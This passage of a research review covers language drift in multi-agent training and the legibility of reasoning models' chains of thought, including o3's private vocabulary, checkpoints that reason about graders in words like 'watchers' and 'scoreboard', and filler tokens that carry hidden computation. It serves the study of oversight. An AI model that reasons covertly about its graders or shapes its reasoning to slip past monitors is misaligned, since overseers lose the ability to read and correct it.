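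After the speaker trained with a listener that learned alongside it, it succeeded 82% of the time with that listener, but its success rate with people fell to 62%. It now wrote messages like "it is camping camping". Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioner made the messages nearly as fluent as the captioner's own, measured by their probability under a general language model. But the success rate with people rose only to 69%, recovering less than half of the loss.

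Lazaridou and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing three types of drift. Structural drift is the loss of grammar. In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe, as when one speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the speaker and listener give a message a meaning that a human reader wouldn't.

To test whether pragmatic drift could occur by itself, one experiment limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward changed only how the speaker chose, the trained listener identified the target 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also changed how both agents processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly.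 The two agents had apparently given the caption some further meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture darker.

The effect was only a few percentage points in a game with two options, but it means no check on the text alone could have caught the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues found it by giving the text to a different reader.

Changing the listener used in training also helped. With a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, instead of one that was still learning, the speaker with the KL penalty reached 75% with people, up from 69%. Another successful method froze the captioner and let the reward affect only which of its 20 candidate captions the speaker sent. The best version reached 86% with people, even though its listener was still learning. However, this method limits the speaker to what the frozen captioner already tends to write.

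### Seeded iterated learning

All these anchors use a frozen model or a supply of human text throughout training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used human text only at the start. They took over the translation game and repeated this cycle:

1. Copy the current English-writing agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its German partner on the task for 4,000 steps.
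3. Have the teacher translate a set of French sentences into English.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
5. Let the German agent adapt to the new student for 300 steps.

The short imitation stage keeps the model's language close to English because, in 200 steps, the student learns the teacher's regular patterns but not all its quirks. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher it had just copied.

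They compared this with mixing human translations into every training step, at different weights.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the initial training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Task plus human text, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Task plus human text, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Task plus human text, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

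Human text at a weight of 1 seems to do almost as well, but these figures come from the point in each run where the German was best. Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020). After about 150,000 steps, the English of the agents trained on the task and human text together suddenly collapsed. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse, and it made the German worse. When the English collapsed, the task and the human text began to push the agents in opposite directions, though Lu and colleagues couldn't say exactly how this caused the drift. Using human text in the teacher's stage of the cycle avoided the collapse.

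Seeded iterated learning didn't remove the tendency to drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated rapidly each time while the German kept improving. They also tried resetting the student to the original model in each cycle, much as STaR restarts from its pretrained model, but progress on the task soon stalled.

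Their version of a KL penalty did worse than no anchor on both languages. This is weak evidence about the penalties in use today, because their reference was a general model of English captions that was not given the French sentence. It could measure whether a message looked like a caption, but not whether it matched that sentence. They attribute the result mainly to the part of the penalty that rewards varied output.

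### Diplomacy and human conventions

The same problem appears in the board game Diplomacy, in moves instead of words. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and can rarely advance without another player's support. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent trained on human games, but a single DORA did poorly against six such agents. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy is safe against any opponent. When cooperation matters, many sets of conventions work equally well among players who share them, and nothing in self-play steers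 agents toward the human set.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planning method called piKL that deals with this. It first trains a model to imitate human games, then looks for moves with a high expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitation model's probabilities. A parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty. Even a small λ favors the move people play more often when two moves are about equally good, but the planner can still choose a rare move that is much better.

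In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, Diplodocus, through self-play, using this planner to choose its moves. Diplodocus learned from the results of these games, while the imitation model stayed fixed. The planner modeled players as having different λ values. In actual games after the first turn, these ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, but Diplodocus chose its own moves with 0.0001. It therefore predicted fairly conventional play from the others while mostly pursuing its own score.

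They tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, always one agent against six humans. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with stronger penalties | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with some weaker penalties | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against frozen imitators of humans | 23% | 6 |
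| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament didn't prove that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Like the negotiation agent, BRBot was trained with frozen partners, and Bakhtin and colleagues think it overfitted to them in a similar way.

Starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent close to it. An agent that first learned to imitate humans, then practiced without a penalty for departing from human play, became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Against a mixed group of other agents it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

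Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, played the full game, including conversation with other players. Its planner learned through self-play with a piKL penalty, but the language model that wrote its messages was trained on internet text and then on messages from human games, never on rewards. The planner gave the language model a set of intended moves, and the model wrote a message to fit them. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero sent 5,277 messages to people who hadn't been told which games included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

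### What carries over to chains of thought

The basic cause of drift in these systems also applies to reasoning training. In all of them, the reward required a message to work for its recipient during training, and the agents stayed closer to English when that recipient had learned from people and was frozen. A CoT's only reader during training is the model that wrote it, so every update changes the writer and the reader together. In that respect, reasoning training resembles the joint training that Lewis and colleagues abandoned.

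But a model that reads its own text probably gains less from changing its language. The two translation agents had learned separately and communicated poorly at first, so adapting the English to suit the German agent brought large gains. A reasoning model is its own reader, so writer and reader use words the same way from the start. It has also learned from far more human text than these small networks had, which should make its prior much stronger, though its training may also go on for much longer.

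Reasoning models also differ from the translation agents in how they are likely to fail. The German agent never saw the French, so the message had to contain everything it needed, in some code. A reasoning model can see the question while it reads its CoT and can do part of the work internally, so its text can lose content without harming the answer, as in the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found CoTs shrinking to vague plans.

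Drift is also harder to measure in a CoT, because there is no reference translation to compare it with. The closest equivalent to the human listener is a second model that didn't train with the first and tries to reach the answer from the CoT. If the second model fails where the first succeeds, the CoT may have a private meaning or may leave something out.

Cicero's solution is the hardest to transfer to reasoning models. Separate parts of Cicero produced the plan and the language, so its designers could reward the plan without changing the language. A reasoning model works out its plan in the CoT, so a reward that improves the plan also affects the wording.

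## How far has the reasoning of current models drifted?

Most current reasoning models seem to write chains of thought that people can still follow. The clearest exception is o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, and several later OpenAI models show some of the same patterns. Researchers disagree about whether any model's reasoning would drift as o3's did if its developer didn't intervene, or whether the drift was specific to OpenAI's training.

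### Four ways to measure drift

With no correct version of a CoT to compare against, researchers use indirect measures, each of which misses some kinds of drift.

One way to measure drift is to count how often a word appears in CoTs and divide by how often it appears in ordinary human text. Bronson Schoen, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, and colleagues did this for o3 in a paper on scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want), using web text from around 2017 as the baseline. Such ratios are easy to calculate but can exaggerate the importance of rare words. If a word occurs once in ten million words online, two uses in a 100,000-word sample of CoTs give it a ratio of 200. A high ratio may also reflect the subject, since "denominator" is much more common in math problems than on the web. The ratio can also miss a familiar word used with a new meaning,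 because the word may appear about as often as usual.

Another measure is the share of tokens in a non-Latin script. In a model that reasons in English, this detects stray Chinese or Russian but misses stray French and any English words used in a private sense. Because the measure is an average, a model that puts single Chinese words into every CoT can get the same figure as one that occasionally writes a whole page of Chinese.

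A language model can also read CoTs and score them, as in Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. This catches broken grammar and nonsense in any script. But the judge may mark text down just for being difficult, and a strong judge may understand text that a person or a small monitor couldn't. A judge can also miss a word used with a new meaning if the sentence still makes sense with the old one.

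The remaining method is to test whether a weaker model can use the CoT. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 CoTs from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. They gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each CoT and had them continue to an answer. A CoT's score is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the portions. For example, if the small models fail when given half the CoT or less and succeed when given more, the score is about 0.5.

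More accurate models tended to write less useful CoTs, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate models after OpenAI's two, ranked first and third. So a more accurate model can still write CoTs that a much weaker model can use.

The score measures language only indirectly, because a small model also struggles when a CoT skips steps, even if every sentence is plain English. Strong models could skip steps here and still get the answer, since Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved. They tested finished models, so they can't tell whether training changed the CoTs. They also left out closed models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning, and did not test human readers.

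The score was related to how well small models could monitor the CoT. When small models judged whether a mathematical CoT was right, the errors they reported were more often real if the CoT came from a model whose CoTs scored well. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once length was controlled for, perhaps because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

The table shows which measures we would expect to detect four invented changes to a CoT.

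| Change | Word rates | Non-Latin share | Judge model | Weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "再买" instead of "then buy" | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Only if it can't read Chinese |
| "Salmon" instead of 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Scoreboard" for whatever grades the model | Only if it becomes common | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A step left out | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if it can't supply the step |

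### o3's vocabulary

o3 often writes words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade" where they make little sense in English. One string that critics quote is "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen and colleagues found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. It is an ordinary English word, if not a common one, so a few stray uses could not produce a ratio that large.

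The strange words were more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for scheming. Counts like these are evidence against the suspicion that researchers had picked out a few bizarre CoTs. 1a3orn had guessed that the published examples might be as rare as one in a thousand, but withdrew the guess after another commenter pointed to the word counts.

Schoen has read many of these CoTs and discussed them on a podcast in 2026. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans Find AI Harder and Harder to Understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports him saying that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became much more frequent as training went on. He estimated that they keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. "Illusions" sometimes seems to mean creating a false impression, but it also appears in the middle of a math problem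 with no apparent connection.

OpenAI's models write their reasoning in one channel and their answer in another. Schoen thinks they use "craft" as the verb for moving from the first to the second, as in "let's craft message to final". If he is right, the word has a fairly stable new use that a reader could learn.

Asking a model what it means by these words doesn't help. Techno 之王 reports that a model that has just written "illusions" many times will say it never used the word. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist has found that the models seem confused when a user writes these words, and takes this as weak evidence that the words have no settled meaning. Schoen replies that a model may treat its reasoning and a user's message so differently that the test shows little.

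### Familiar words for the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Schoen and OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya describe a change that is harder to notice than words like "marinade". They studied metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored from outside its scenario. Their study used checkpoints, or saved copies, of o3 from part of its capabilities training, which is reinforcement learning meant to make a model better at tasks. This training came before any safety training.

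Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five tests of the model's behavior. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later ones used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. For example, in a story about a sports club, "scoreboard" would normally mean the board at the sports ground, but a late checkpoint might use it for whatever scores the model's own response. They needed extensive manual review to find these terms.

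This is the most direct evidence of semantic drift in a large reasoning model, because it comes from one model over a single training run. But the model also reasoned more about graders as that run went on, so more of its uses of "watchers" would refer to them even if it could always have used the word that way. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the words that early and late checkpoints use in passages that are clearly about the grader.

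The meanings could also be recovered, at least with effort. Sorting the uses into those inside and outside the story required a person or model to work out from context what each one referred to. A monitor that reads whole passages might therefore understand them, but a search for words like "grader" would miss "scoreboard".

GPT-5's use of the word "Redwood" may have misled expert readers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was in a test but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five tests, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI", and in one of them it reached about 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens. They compared its uses across tests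 rather than across checkpoints, so their results don't show when its meaning broadened.

### Where the repetition came from

The most extreme o3 text repeats itself. In one chain of thought that nostalgebraist examined, the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before it escaped the loop. Such repetition seems to contribute nothing to the reasoning.

Schoen now attributes the loops almost entirely to the safety training that followed capabilities training. During safety training, OpenAI trained o3 directly on CoTs, using supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about its safety rules. Schoen bases his view on the finding that o3's CoTs from before this training contain much less repetition, which he says surprised him.

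The earlier CoTs are not ordinary English either. The examples that OpenAI published from a late capabilities checkpoint include "They can inspect vantage of conversation", "Myself want to pass" and "(makes illusions)". Safety training therefore didn't introduce all of the odd vocabulary, though it seems to have made the model repeat those words.

If o3's repetition came from a later stage of training, it is weak evidence about why the vocabulary appeared during capabilities training. That possibility weakens the argument that the repetition rules out compression as a cause. Compression, residue and a more useful private vocabulary all remain possible explanations.

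### Later OpenAI models

The excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble o3's CoTs and include some of the same words, such as "marinade" and "illusions". The same kind of training may have produced the same drift again. The newer models may also have inherited it, either because they share a base model with o3 or because OpenAI trained them on text that o3 wrote.

Apollo Research has measured non-Latin script in three of these models. OpenAI reports the figures in its February 2026 system card, the safety report released with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

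| Model | Non-Latin share of reasoning tokens | Per 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's share is about 34 times that of GPT-5, but the share didn't rise steadily from model to model, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest of all. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, so a reader or monitor that knows the language could follow such text. Foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so the average may exaggerate how often they appear in normal reasoning.

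By 2026, OpenAI's models were also reasoning in a clipped style. In one sample from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user tells GPT-5.6 Sol not to reason about a question, and the model writes "Need derive somehow but forbidden analysis". The grammar is poor, but the meaning is clear enough, and a person might write it in a hurry.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally understand the raw chains of thought, but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear. They expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense to a reader with the right background, such as someone who knew the categories in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules.

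The institute assessed Astra's language qualitatively, so its findings can't be compared directly with Apollo's token shares. Its testers also analyzed single exchanges, although they had preliminary evidence that Astra may write less legibly in the later turns of a long task, and much of the programming work people do with such models involves long tasks. Meta's Code World Model had a similar weakness.

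OpenAI also found that Astra's CoTs tend to be shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and are more often empty or nearly empty. A count of strange words per 1,000 tokens would not detect this change, although a reader learns nothing from an empty CoT.

### DeepSeek-R1 on two hosting services

For a time, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to be an example of unreadable reasoning from another company. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose had GPT-4o grade the chains of thought of R1 and other models, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its chains of thought were complete gibberish.

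R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it and sell access. Jose had used a service called Targon. nostalgebraist, who had found R1's CoTs readable, repeated the experiment with Jose's code but a different service, Novita. In both experiments, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 GPQA questions, without seeing the multiple-choice options.

| | Targon | Novita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
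| CoTs scoring 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| CoTs scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both services were offering the same trained model, so drift during training can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Targon was running R1 badly. To check whether hard questions had caused both the gibberish and the wrong answers, nostalgebraist compared the two services on the same questions. On questions where Targon's CoTs had averaged 7 or higher, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

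DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. A third service, Microsoft's Azure, often returned no final answer, apparently because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. nostalgebraist therefore relied on Novita alone. Still, mistakes in running a model could easily make it less accurate, but it is hard to see how they could have made Novita's R1 both more readable and more accurate.

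Jose found the replication convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that some of his paper's conclusions were no longer well supported. He said he should have tested the services' accuracy before choosing one. He also said the judge had given some CoTs high illegibility scores when they were legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem. He believes his results for Qwen models depend less on the choice of service, but he isn't confident of this.

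Roytburg and colleagues' results are also consistent with R1 being readable, since small models could make good use of its chains of thought. None of this applies to R1-Zero, which was trained without readable starting examples. DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero mixed languages.

### Is drift the default?

Schoen thinks that training on outcome rewards changes the meanings of words unless the developer acts to prevent it. He compares this to the notes a person types on a phone, which develop their own shorthand because nobody else has to read them. He doesn't claim that models invent a new language or end up in loops. He thinks developers could probably prevent the drift with little effort but doubts that they will be disciplined enough to do so.

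His main evidence is the change in o3's vocabulary during capabilities training. He also cites R1-Zero and the gibberish in Meta's model as evidence from other companies. When a model's CoTs are in tidy English, he suspects the developer trained on them in some way or started from an earlier model's readable CoTs. He points to Anthropic, which trained on the CoTs of several generations of its models.

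nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that o3 is the exception. nostalgebraist has read CoTs from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other model families, and found even o3's CoTs from before safety training less readable than any of these. In nostalgebraist's view, the pressure to solve problems doesn't yet determine how a model writes, so the result depends on where training starts and on details of the set-up.

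1a3orn attributes o3's strange language to flawed training, and argues that better training would have made o3 both more readable and more capable, so the strangeness should disappear as OpenAI improves its methods. 1a3orn also expects models to give some words more specialized meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but considers this ordinary jargon. Schoen disagrees, because even a small change in a word's meaning can prevent a monitor from recognizing what the model is reasoning about.

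Their views lead to different predictions.

| Situation | Schoen | nostalgebraist and 1a3orn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer trains for a long time on outcomes alone and does nothing to shape the CoT | Words change meaning significantly | The CoT can stay readable if it starts out readable and training goes well |
| A capable model writes readable CoTs | Its developer probably shaped them, directly or indirectly | No special measures are needed to explain this |
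| A developer fixes faults in its training but does not target language | Drift continues | Strange text becomes rarer |

The situation in the first row would be the best test, but companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to recognize it. Schoen therefore says that the readable CoTs of models such as Gemini and Grok are no evidence either way.

nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's view almost impossible to refute. An unreadable CoT counts in its favor, while a readable one can always be put down to some measure that the developer didn't disclose. Those undisclosed measures would also have to work better than the one known case at OpenAI, where training on o3's CoTs made them more repetitive. Schoen answers that this was safety training, and that its effects say little about other ways of training on a CoT.

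The objection is fair for finished models, but Schoen's view can be tested on training runs. If a developer published checkpoints from a long run and documented everything that had shaped the CoT, researchers could look for changes of meaning as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did. Stable meanings in several such runs would be strong evidence against his view. The other side also needs a result that would count against it, because its supporters could otherwise blame any new case of drift on flawed training. They would find that hard to do if a well-documented run produced both strong results and strange language.

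There are also fewer independent cases than there are models. 1a3orn points out that developers often train a new model on the previous model's CoTs before reinforcement learning begins, so a style can pass from one generation to the next. This means o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may not be three separate cases of drift, and several generations of readable models from one company may likewise reflect one readable starting point.

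GPT-6 Astra provides some newer evidence because OpenAI has disclosed a little about its training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's CoTs. The UK institute could generally understand them anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Schoen's view. But Schoen would predict the increase in unclear phrases, which runs against 1a3orn's expectation that the strangeness would fade. OpenAI did not disclose the indirect influences that matter most to the argument, such as whether Astra first learned to reason from earlier models' CoTs.

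## Do models reason better in language that people cannot read?

If strange text helps a model reason, an anchor such as a KL penalty or a reward for readable English reduces performance, and a developer who drops the anchor can overtake competitors who keep it. Otherwise, anchors have little effect on performance.

People who say that strange text "helps" can mean different things.

| Claim | What to compare the strange text with | Cost of an anchor if the claim is true |
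| --- | --- | --- |
| It is better than English | Readable reasoning by an equally well-trained model | Lower accuracy or longer CoTs |
| It is better than no text | The same CoT without the strange passage | Little, if readable text can do the same job |
| It is harmless residue | The same CoT without the strange passage | None |

Jose pointed out in the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that DeepSeek-R1's gibberish could be better than no text and still worse than English. nostalgebraist agreed, and had only meant that the gibberish was worse than the readable reasoning R1 could have written.

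Most of the experiments are about switching between human languages, which researchers can easily count and block in open models. Many of the people who might oversee a model can't read Chinese, but it isn't a private language, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about text like o3's.

### How often models switch languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same 500 math problems in Chinese and in English, and counted how often the models switched between the two languages, ignoring mathematical notation. The table covers six of the models.

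| Model | Main training | Chinese problems with a switch | English problems with a switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and a reward for consistent language | 27.1% | 0% |

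The models that switched languages most did so on problems written in Chinese, where they switched to English. QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged about seven switches per Chinese problem, but only 4.3% of its tokens were in English. Many switches were for a single technical term, such as "undefined", which is one token in English, while either Chinese equivalent would have taken two. When the model was stuck, it sometimes changed language completely, but often still failed.

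Li and colleagues think outcome rewards cause the switching. In a small model they tracked, switching became more common during training. Attempts that mixed languages also scored higher than other attempts in the same group, so GRPO reinforced them. The switching may have contributed to the higher scores or merely accompanied them. R1-Zero fits their explanation poorly, because it switched less than R1 even though only R1 had a reward for consistent language. They suspect this result arose because they always took each model's most probable next token instead of sampling.

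### Confining a model to one language

Li and colleagues tested whether the switches help by blocking every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on those problems but switches to English anyway, because switching usually helps.

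Blocking words, like deleting them, forces a model to continue from text it wouldn't normally write. That alone could lower accuracy, even if English contributed nothing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The exam result shows that this disruption doesn't always outweigh the benefit of staying in one language, but we can't tell how much of the 5.6 points the disruption explains.

A gentler test changes the language at one point in a CoT and compares the answers with and without the change. Li and colleagues used such comparisons to train a small network that predicts from the model's activations whether a switch will help. Using its predictions to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the exam problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five splits of the data. Some switches therefore seem to help and others to hurt, but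 the gain from choosing among them is small.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, changed the language without blocking any words. Their benchmark, XReasoning, has 370 math and science questions in each of 11 languages. When they asked models to reason in a particular language, the models often used English or Chinese instead. They then wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning themselves, in the requested language, stating that it would think in that language. The table shows averages over the 11 languages.

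| Model | Questions | CoTs in the requested language | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME (competition math) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | GPQA (graduate science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MGSM (school math) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
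| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The CoTs became readable to more users, but the models lost between 7 and 15 points of accuracy on the hard questions. This is a trade-off for someone who reads only Thai or Swahili, but not for someone who reads English, because reasoning in English consistently gave higher accuracy, even when the question was in another language.

Other studies suggest that models do best in the languages they know best. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, controlled which script a model could use. Models given questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese became more accurate when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese characters. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed 80,532 responses from three small reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The odds of a correct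 answer were nearly twice as high when the model reasoned mainly in English as when it reasoned mainly in the question's language. Among responses that mixed languages, correct answers were more common when the foreign words were accurate and less common when the model switched languages very often.

These associations don't prove that the language caused the success. But Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned models to translate sentences into English, with no examples of reasoning. The models' accuracy on reasoning questions in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba rose by 2.3 points. That makes sense if models often switch languages to restate a question in one they handle better.

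### How much of the cost is lack of practice?

Retraining a model in a new language makes reasoning in that language less unfamiliar. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) took two small models that always reasoned in English and fine-tuned them on about 2.5 million translated examples in one of four languages. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and staying in that language. The table shows average accuracy over six tests in the new language.

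| Language | Model | Reasoning in English | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | SmolLM3-3B | 63.5% | 55.8% | 63.7% |
| German | OpenThinker3-7B | 59.9% | 42.6% | 60.7% |
| Italian | SmolLM3-3B | 64.9% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Italian | OpenThinker3-7B | 63.3% | 44.2% | 64.7% |
| Spanish | SmolLM3-3B | 66.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Spanish | OpenThinker3-7B | 69.9% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
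| French | SmolLM3-3B | 64.5% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| French | OpenThinker3-7B | 67.9% | 45.4% | 58.7% |

In German and Italian, both models ended at least as accurate as they had been when reasoning in English. By these figures, OpenThinker3-7B recovered most of its loss in French but only about a third in Spanish. The French result is the only one that supports Gurgurov and colleagues' statement that the models recovered most of the loss in Spanish and French.

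The comparison also favors the retrained models, because the English-reasoning versions got no extra training. When Gurgurov and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B on the English examples, its average score on English tests rose from 74.3% to 77.0%. Even the German and Italian models might therefore be less accurate than an English-reasoning model given the same amount of extra training.

Performance may drop more when a model reasons in a language further from English. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason only in Japanese. The model was competitive on most English tests but weaker on several Japanese ones, possibly because most of its training problems were in English.

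Rewarding a model for reasoning in a language does little if the model almost never reasons in it. Jinnai started from a model that had already had extra pretraining on Japanese text, and the model switched to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. The original Qwen-3-8B, without that pretraining, got the same fine-tuning and the same reward for Japanese. Only 6 of its 192 CoTs contained any Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the count was the same after 15,000.

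In 2025 experiments with ciphers and other encodings, models also reasoned worse in encodings that were rare in their pretraining data. A private language would be rarer still, so a model that suddenly adopted one would probably lose accuracy. Gradual drift could avoid much of that loss, because each small change starts from text the model already handles well. Reasoning in German reduced accuracy much less once the models had practiced it, and the same might be true of a strange dialect that a model practices over a long training run.

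### Is there anything to gain beyond human language?

If models reason best in English because they have seen so much of it, a language designed for reasoning might beat English after enough practice. In *the unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn doubts that such a language would help much. People rarely invent a language to solve a problem. Lojban, an artificial language built to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, hasn't featured in important scientific discoveries. Calculus did need new notation, but that was a small addition to existing languages. Models could also fit much more into English, since a good essay contains far more information per sentence than a typical chain of thought.

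One commenter replies that the comparison with people is misleading. A person has to make a deliberate effort to invent a language, while training adjusts a model's internal representation of every token as a side effect of whatever else the model learns. That makes a new language easier for a model to acquire, but it doesn't show that the language would be better for reasoning.

Developers can also create an unreadable language on purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason in abstract tokens with no human-readable meaning. With this method, the model doesn't have to discover the language by chance, so the method's existence is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would lead there.

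DeepSeek's comparison is the most relevant to ordinary training. Rewarding R1 for consistent language slightly lowered its accuracy, which is some evidence that mixing human languages gives a small advantage. None of these experiments shows that a model reasons better in text that no human could read.

### Strange text compared with no text

There is stronger evidence that text can help without meaning anything. When Wei and colleagues had a model write dots before answering in 2022, it did no better than when it answered immediately. Many newer models benefit from filler text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus improved the most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 already got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without filler, and it got them all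 right with filler.

Models can also write the filler themselves. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, when asked not to reason in words and shown examples with filler, wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. These figures may be too favorable if the model tended to skip the filler on harder problems. Filler helped only when it came after the question, probably because each extra token then lets the model process the question further internally.

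These tests compared meaningless text with an immediate answer, so they support the claim that such text can be better than no text, but not that it is better than English. They also used filler that researchers asked for rather than strange words that appeared during training.

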